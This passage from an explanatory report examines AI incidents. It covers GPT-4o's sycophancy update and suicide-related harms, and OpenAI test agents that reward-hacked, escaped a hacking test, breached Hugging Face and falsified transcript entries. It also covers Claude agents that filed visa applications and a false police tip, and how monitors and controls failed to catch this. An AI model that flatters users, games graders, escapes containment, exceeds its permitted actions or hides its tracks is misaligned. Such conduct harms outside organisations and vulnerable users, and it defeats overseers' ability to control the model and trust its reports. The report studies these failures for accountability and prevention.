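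Other Dutch authorities may find it hard to learn from the case. In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that the government's guidance on algorithms is often unknown or too complex, and that entries in the Algorithm Register are incomplete. Smart Check's entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. The entry still contains the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally, and it omits the pilot's results.

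## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

A consumer chatbot reaches far more people than Amsterdam's welfare model did, and far faster. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when its maker, OpenAI, released an update that made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but other versions can also agree too much, which can be dangerous for people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts or delusions.

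### The April 2025 update

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from users' feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

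These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of the company's two post-mortems. Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of honesty. In this case, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In one stage of training, OpenAI's models write responses to prompts, and the company scores them with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal,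 which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins:

honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

flattering: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

If the two signals have equal weight, the honest reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. Training now favours flattery, although the main signal still scores the honest reply higher by as much as before.

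The results of OpenAI's routine tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. Staged release protects users only if engineers measure what is going wrong. This test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery and it probably improved the new version's results.

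Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company relied on the good test results instead and launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The shorter post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. Most importantly, it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. In April the testers had noticed the problem, but no rule required OpenAI to act on their doubts. The new rule is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides whether a tester's doubts are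 serious enough to stop a launch.

### Self-harm and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They say that over several months it gave him information about suicide methods, validated his despair and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. According to the complaint, it sometimes included details of crisis services but continued the conversation.

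The parents blame design choices, including ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its human-like manner and its sycophancy. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o sooner. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

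No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI reported that a California court has joined similar cases into one proceeding. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on 1 December.

If the allegations are right, the April rollback did not solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model the Raines consider defective. OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

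OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued the company, described ChatGPT's safeguards and where they fell short. OpenAI trains the model to refuse instructions for self-harm and to direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. A separate program, called a classifier, checks responses and blocks unsafe ones. But OpenAI admitted that the classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later.

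Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose each reply to a person in crisis has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 1,000 is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Testing the model one message at a time would show 99.9% safe replies and miss failures that appear only in long conversations. The people most at risk may also be those who talk to ChatGPT longest, so engineers need to test whole conversations. OpenAI has since built tests from long, difficult conversations and reported that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. In 2026 it was also testing "safety summaries", meant to help the model recognise danger that emerges only over many messages. OpenAI still described recognising such danger as a difficult, long-term challenge.

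### OpenAI's estimates and its work with clinicians

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company released an improved version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped to develop or test the improved version. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad responses into detailed guides, which it used to train and grade the model.

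Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users show signs of distress. It put the share whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at about 0.15% in a given week. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that August, according to Newswav's *Parents sue OpenAI over California teen's death*, so this is

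700,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,050,000 people a week

The table applies the same user total to OpenAI's other estimates and adds its test results. Some people appear in more than one column.

| | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania | Heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| People, out of 700 million | 1,050,000 | 490,000 | 1,050,000 |
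| Acceptable responses in automated tests, before and after the update | 77% to 91% | 27% to 92% | 50% to 97% |
| Reduction in bad responses compared with GPT-4o, as graded by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

Many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will mention them to one, so these numbers don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. The responsibility is still large. Even if the model responded well to 99% of the people in the first column, more than 10,000 people a week would get a bad response. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

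The test results show progress, but clinicians found a smaller improvement than automated grading did. For psychosis and mania, automated grading showed the share of bad responses falling from 73% with the first version of GPT-5 to 8% with the updated one, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found only 39% fewer bad responses than with GPT-4o. OpenAI had already reported that the first version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement. The tests used different sets of conversations, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the clinicians' figure seems safer to rely on, although they reached the same verdict on a response only 71 to 77% of the time.

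OpenAI also estimated that bad responses in real use had fallen by 65 to 80%, but outsiders do not know the starting rate, so they cannot tell how common bad responses still are. The company defined a good response, chose the test conversations and published the scores, and outsiders could not examine the real conversations. Above all, the figures measure only whether the model followed OpenAI's guides, and nobody measured whether users sought help or whether fewer of them came to harm. The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, could compare its predictions with what happened to patients.

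### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT before and after the launch. The institute ran its first tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. It published the results in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which it updated on 7 October.

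After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. It still refused explicit sexual role play, but some other protections had got worse. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe product.

Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts about serious danger. Testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a pattern probably reduces false alarms, but it is a poor rule when a teenager's first message on the subject is already serious. ChatGPT is also supposed to estimate users' ages, but accounts registered to adults never switched to the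 teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13.

Common Sense Media's institute gets some of its funding from technology companies, including makers of products it tests, though it says it alone controls the results. Its testers posed as teenagers, and real teenagers may write differently. The missed referrals don't directly contradict OpenAI's 91%, because the two organisations used different prompts and standards. But the missing alerts are hard to dismiss, because a parent would expect an alert in exactly those conversations.

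### Legislators and attorneys general

California enacted SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) adds that operators must remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

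From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and which protocols they use. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish data from them. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025).

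The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the chatbot has more users or if it detects distress better. It also leaves out the cases that the Youth AI Safety Institute found most worrying, in which the chatbot should have made a referral and didn't. Outside auditors could have looked for those cases, but legislators replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and some supporters then withdrew their backing, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. SB 243 also requires only annual totals, whereas the state's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires developers to report individual critical safety incidents.

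It is not entirely clear how far SB 243 applies to ChatGPT. Another of the California Legislature's analyses contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the Raines' complaint is about a general-use chatbot that a teenager came to treat as a companion, so a law that covered products based on their marketing would miss the case many people have in mind.

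The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. State attorneys general sued under existing consumer protection laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT as safe. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

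On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight suits were separate but coordinated, sharing lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing.

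OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that states should make policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI has a point, because a court order against it would not change other chatbots. But Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that Meta agreed to new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement in August and quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. Associated Press also points out that all the states' allegations may date from before ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

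Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, which neither SB 243 nor a voluntary post-mortem does. But they may also make companies less candid, because plaintiffs can use what a company discloses. OpenAI's admissions about sycophancy and long conversations, for example, help the people suing it as well as other developers. Pilots who report to NASA have some protection against their reports being used this way, but chatbot companies that publish their mistakes do not.

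### When a company should alert the police

In August 2025 OpenAI had different rules for users who might harm others and users who might harm themselves. If its systems detected someone planning to hurt other people, a small team reviewed the conversations and could ban the account. The team could also refer the case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

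The rule on harm to others had already failed to produce a warning in one case. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account of a person in British Columbia, Canada, for violent content. Reviewers banned the account but decided it showed no "credible and imminent planning", so they did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, aged 18, killed two relatives at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then died by suicide, DW reported.

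Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account's activity and that some wanted to contact the police, but managers decided against it. Edelson, a law firm, represents the Raines against OpenAI, so it has an interest in this version of events. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

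O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks on the thresholds its automated systems use.

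O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found the attacker's in time. Engineers routinely rerun old cases when they change a test, and reviewers could do the same when they change a threshold. The ban achieved little because the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders had missed. The company found that account only after the police released the attacker's name.

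The objection to a low threshold is that it would send the police to many innocent people. OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson. The numbers support this concern. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users is planning an attack, which is 1,000 people. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everybody else would flag

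900 attackers and about 100,000 other people

Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. People, including those who most need to talk to someone, would also become more guarded if they knew that a dark joke or a draft of a crime novel might bring officers to their door.

This is a strong argument against referring every flag automatically, but a weaker defence of the decision in June 2025, because by then people had read the conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. The new criteria seem better, because someone planning violence may never describe the whole plan to a chatbot. They will also produce more mistaken referrals, so OpenAI should publish how many referrals it makes and how many the police consider justified. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police would have found and could have done eight months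 earlier.

For self-harm, OpenAI has tried to avoid the privacy problem by asking for consent in advance. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect serious danger. This respects users' wishes, but it can't help people who never sign up, and nobody planning to attack others would sign up.

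British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, arguing that it should have warned the police. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October the company asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until OpenAI releases the conversations, voluntarily or by court order, the public can't judge whether its reviewers misread the threat in June 2025 or correctly followed a bad rule.

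## AI agents that acted outside their tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI incident can begin before a company releases the system involved. AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a restricted test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that agents in its tests had filed visa applications on a live US government website and sent a police department a false tip about a homicide.

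OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype was behind most of the activity. OpenAI said the agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

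### Eight weeks of scattered warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an early warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared internal service, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. In the first week of July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about these messages or understand why they mattered.

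On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. One likely reason is that the test asked agents to hack, so signs of hacking looked normal. But the agents were supposed to attack a target inside the test, not OpenAI's own network.

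Stopping that run alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion came from runs that started on 7 July or later. It would have helped if someone had connected the alert with what the other team saw in May. Together, the two events suggested that agents in different settings kept finding ways past their limits, which was a reason to suspend the whole test. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone with the authority to suspend it knew about both.

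Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and on 6 July told JFrog, which makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. Telling JFrog helped its other customers, but the repair dealt with particular flaws while the agents were still looking for new ones. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

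The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off access and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. It did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, while OpenAI had the records of its own agents.

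OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a customer whether the intrusion at Hugging Face had affected its data. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have linked the intrusion to OpenAI that day. That would have been too late to prevent the intrusion, but it could have prevented a further break-in on 19 July, when agents got deeper into OpenAI's own research systems.

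The alert that finally led responders to the answer came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. They began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

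OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. That may be chance, but it is a good reason for the round-the-clock paging that OpenAI has since promised for its most severe alerts.

Executives across the industry pressed for details after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and on 24 July the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By 29 July Hugging Face had published its own 23-page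 account, to which OpenAI contributed, Fortune reported. Other developers were running similar tests and had reason to want a detailed account quickly, and they got one from Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, before OpenAI, which caused it, published its own.

### Causes and repairs

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. The models had learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as the developers intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received the reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the research model.

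The hacking test itself gave agents a reason to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. The models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to turn to methods outside the rules. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was therefore about

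(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up.

Engineers could delete the unsolved tasks, but some of those are only difficult, and engineers need them to measure a more capable model. They could also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. But someone would have to know which tasks are impossible, and the agent might learn to give up on hard ones.

The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran models on the hacking test with the instructions and controls of Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is reassuring for Codex users, but Hugging Face was exposed to models running without those controls. Outsiders bear some of the risk of a company's internal tests but have no say in how it runs them.

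OpenAI has reduced its research systems' internet access and is putting several independent barriers around risky tests, so that a single flaw is not enough for a model to get out. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects concerning activity. If staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

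OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an event is much easier to detect after studying it for weeks. An alert did reach staff on 27 June, and they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule on pausing is therefore probably the more important change, since it would have required them to have a firm reason to continue.

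The repairs did not prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had not done this in June. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A faster switch makes it easier to decide to stop, especially if staff can halt one kind of test without interrupting everything else. It does not shorten the time needed to work out what is happening, which probably took up most of the five and a half hours on 19 July.

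### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also invited two nonprofits: METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

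*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. The inquiry's three investigators concluded instead that most of the effort went into fooling the program that graded the test, and that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. The agents expected the grader to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

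Storing the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that are looking for information about the grader. Clearer instructions may not be enough either, because agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and still joined in.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what an agent reasoned and did. Many were far too long for a person to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement was worse than a human researcher's and whose work was hard to check. A small part of the agents' communication was missing, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but better-disguised tampering would have been harder to notice. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had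 blocked access to it.

On their first visit they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI brought them back and gave them far more, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have been less accurate and nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected it.

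The scope of the investigation is easier to criticise. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and what the agents did, thought, concealed and shared. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. None concerned the people at OpenAI. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff let the run continue. The scope also excluded the events of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the human decisions that might have stopped the incident.

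OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry and state whether important material was missing. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. These terms were better than those in June, when, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

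METR also depends on good relations with the companies it examines. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces this problem. The independent agency that CSET proposes would avoid it if legislators let the agency investigate without an invitation.

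METR wants root-cause investigations to become routine after incidents like this one. In a post on 28 July, it said they could cover questions such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The August inquiry covered none of these. The first two matter most for prevention, because investigators can explain one attack without finding out whether the next model has learned the same habits.

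In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors who already have access might hear about something like the May sighting while it is still minor, but they can act on it only if their scope includes how staff handle warnings.

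### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

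That search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, before METR had examined anything. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models, detected the problem in its own hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 and published a report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice, but has since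 stopped doing so. Because it ran the test itself, the institute had its own evidence of what had happened and did not need to rely on Anthropic.

The October disclosures were about less dramatic behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on servers, submitting forms it should not have submitted, and working around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

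The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the form there to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip was flagged as spam, and Philadelphia police did not pass it on for investigation.

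Agents also submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when Anthropic found them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that the agents turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load.

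In both cases, something outside the AI system kept the harm small. A detective could have spent time on the tip, or suspected an innocent person because of it. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less serious than the earlier intrusions, which seems fair, but the engineering faults behind them are still worth fixing. Ending the test when its practice site failed to load would have prevented the visa applications. A list of forbidden actions is a weaker safeguard, because whoever writes it must anticipate everything a model might do.

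Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has also built a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It is well suited to the intrusions, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to be using live webpages. Turning off the internet prevents that kind of incident, but makes the tests less like customers' use of Claude.

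### Time to detect, notify and publish

Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The table splits the delay into two periods, which had different causes. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer detected it | Developer notified those affected | Developer published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July, link found 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
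| Claude's fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| First visa application | May | By early October | Early October | 9 October |

Both companies published fairly soon after they knew what had happened. The tip became public 83 days after the model sent it, and Anthropic did not know about it for roughly 70 of those days. OpenAI took about a week to detect the intrusion at Hugging Face, then notified Hugging Face and published within two days. However, OpenAI had evidence of the underlying behaviour from the sighting in late May, about eight weeks before it understood how serious the behaviour was.

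A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have saved days at most in these cases. Better monitoring during tests could save weeks, and so could reports from the people affected. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The police received the tip on the first day but had no reason to think an AI model had written it. If agents identified themselves and their developer whenever they submitted a form, a website's staff would know which company to contact.

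The political response has focused on disclosure. After Anthropic's October report, the White House's AI task force demanded that companies disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and called this "not optional", Cross reported. A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July cited the Hugging Face incident but would require companies to report only certain events outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they got out, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report that incident.

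## The US government's ten practices for incidents with AI agents

On 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend theirs. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Google and Meta had by then also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

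The ten practices come from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The president ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The practices therefore cover agents that companies already have.

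### How the guidance came about

The government's earlier work mostly treated AI as a target for attackers. In 2024 CISA ran two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talked through how they would respond to an imagined attack on an AI system. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such attacks.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed more broadly to make AI part of existing plans for incident response in government and business. It called for NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment, including "fly-away kits" that responders can carry to the site of an incident.

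NIST then held a workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from AI misuse or malfunction. CISA's playbook dealt with the first kind. The second includes criminals using a model to help build a weapon and chatbots encouraging delusions.

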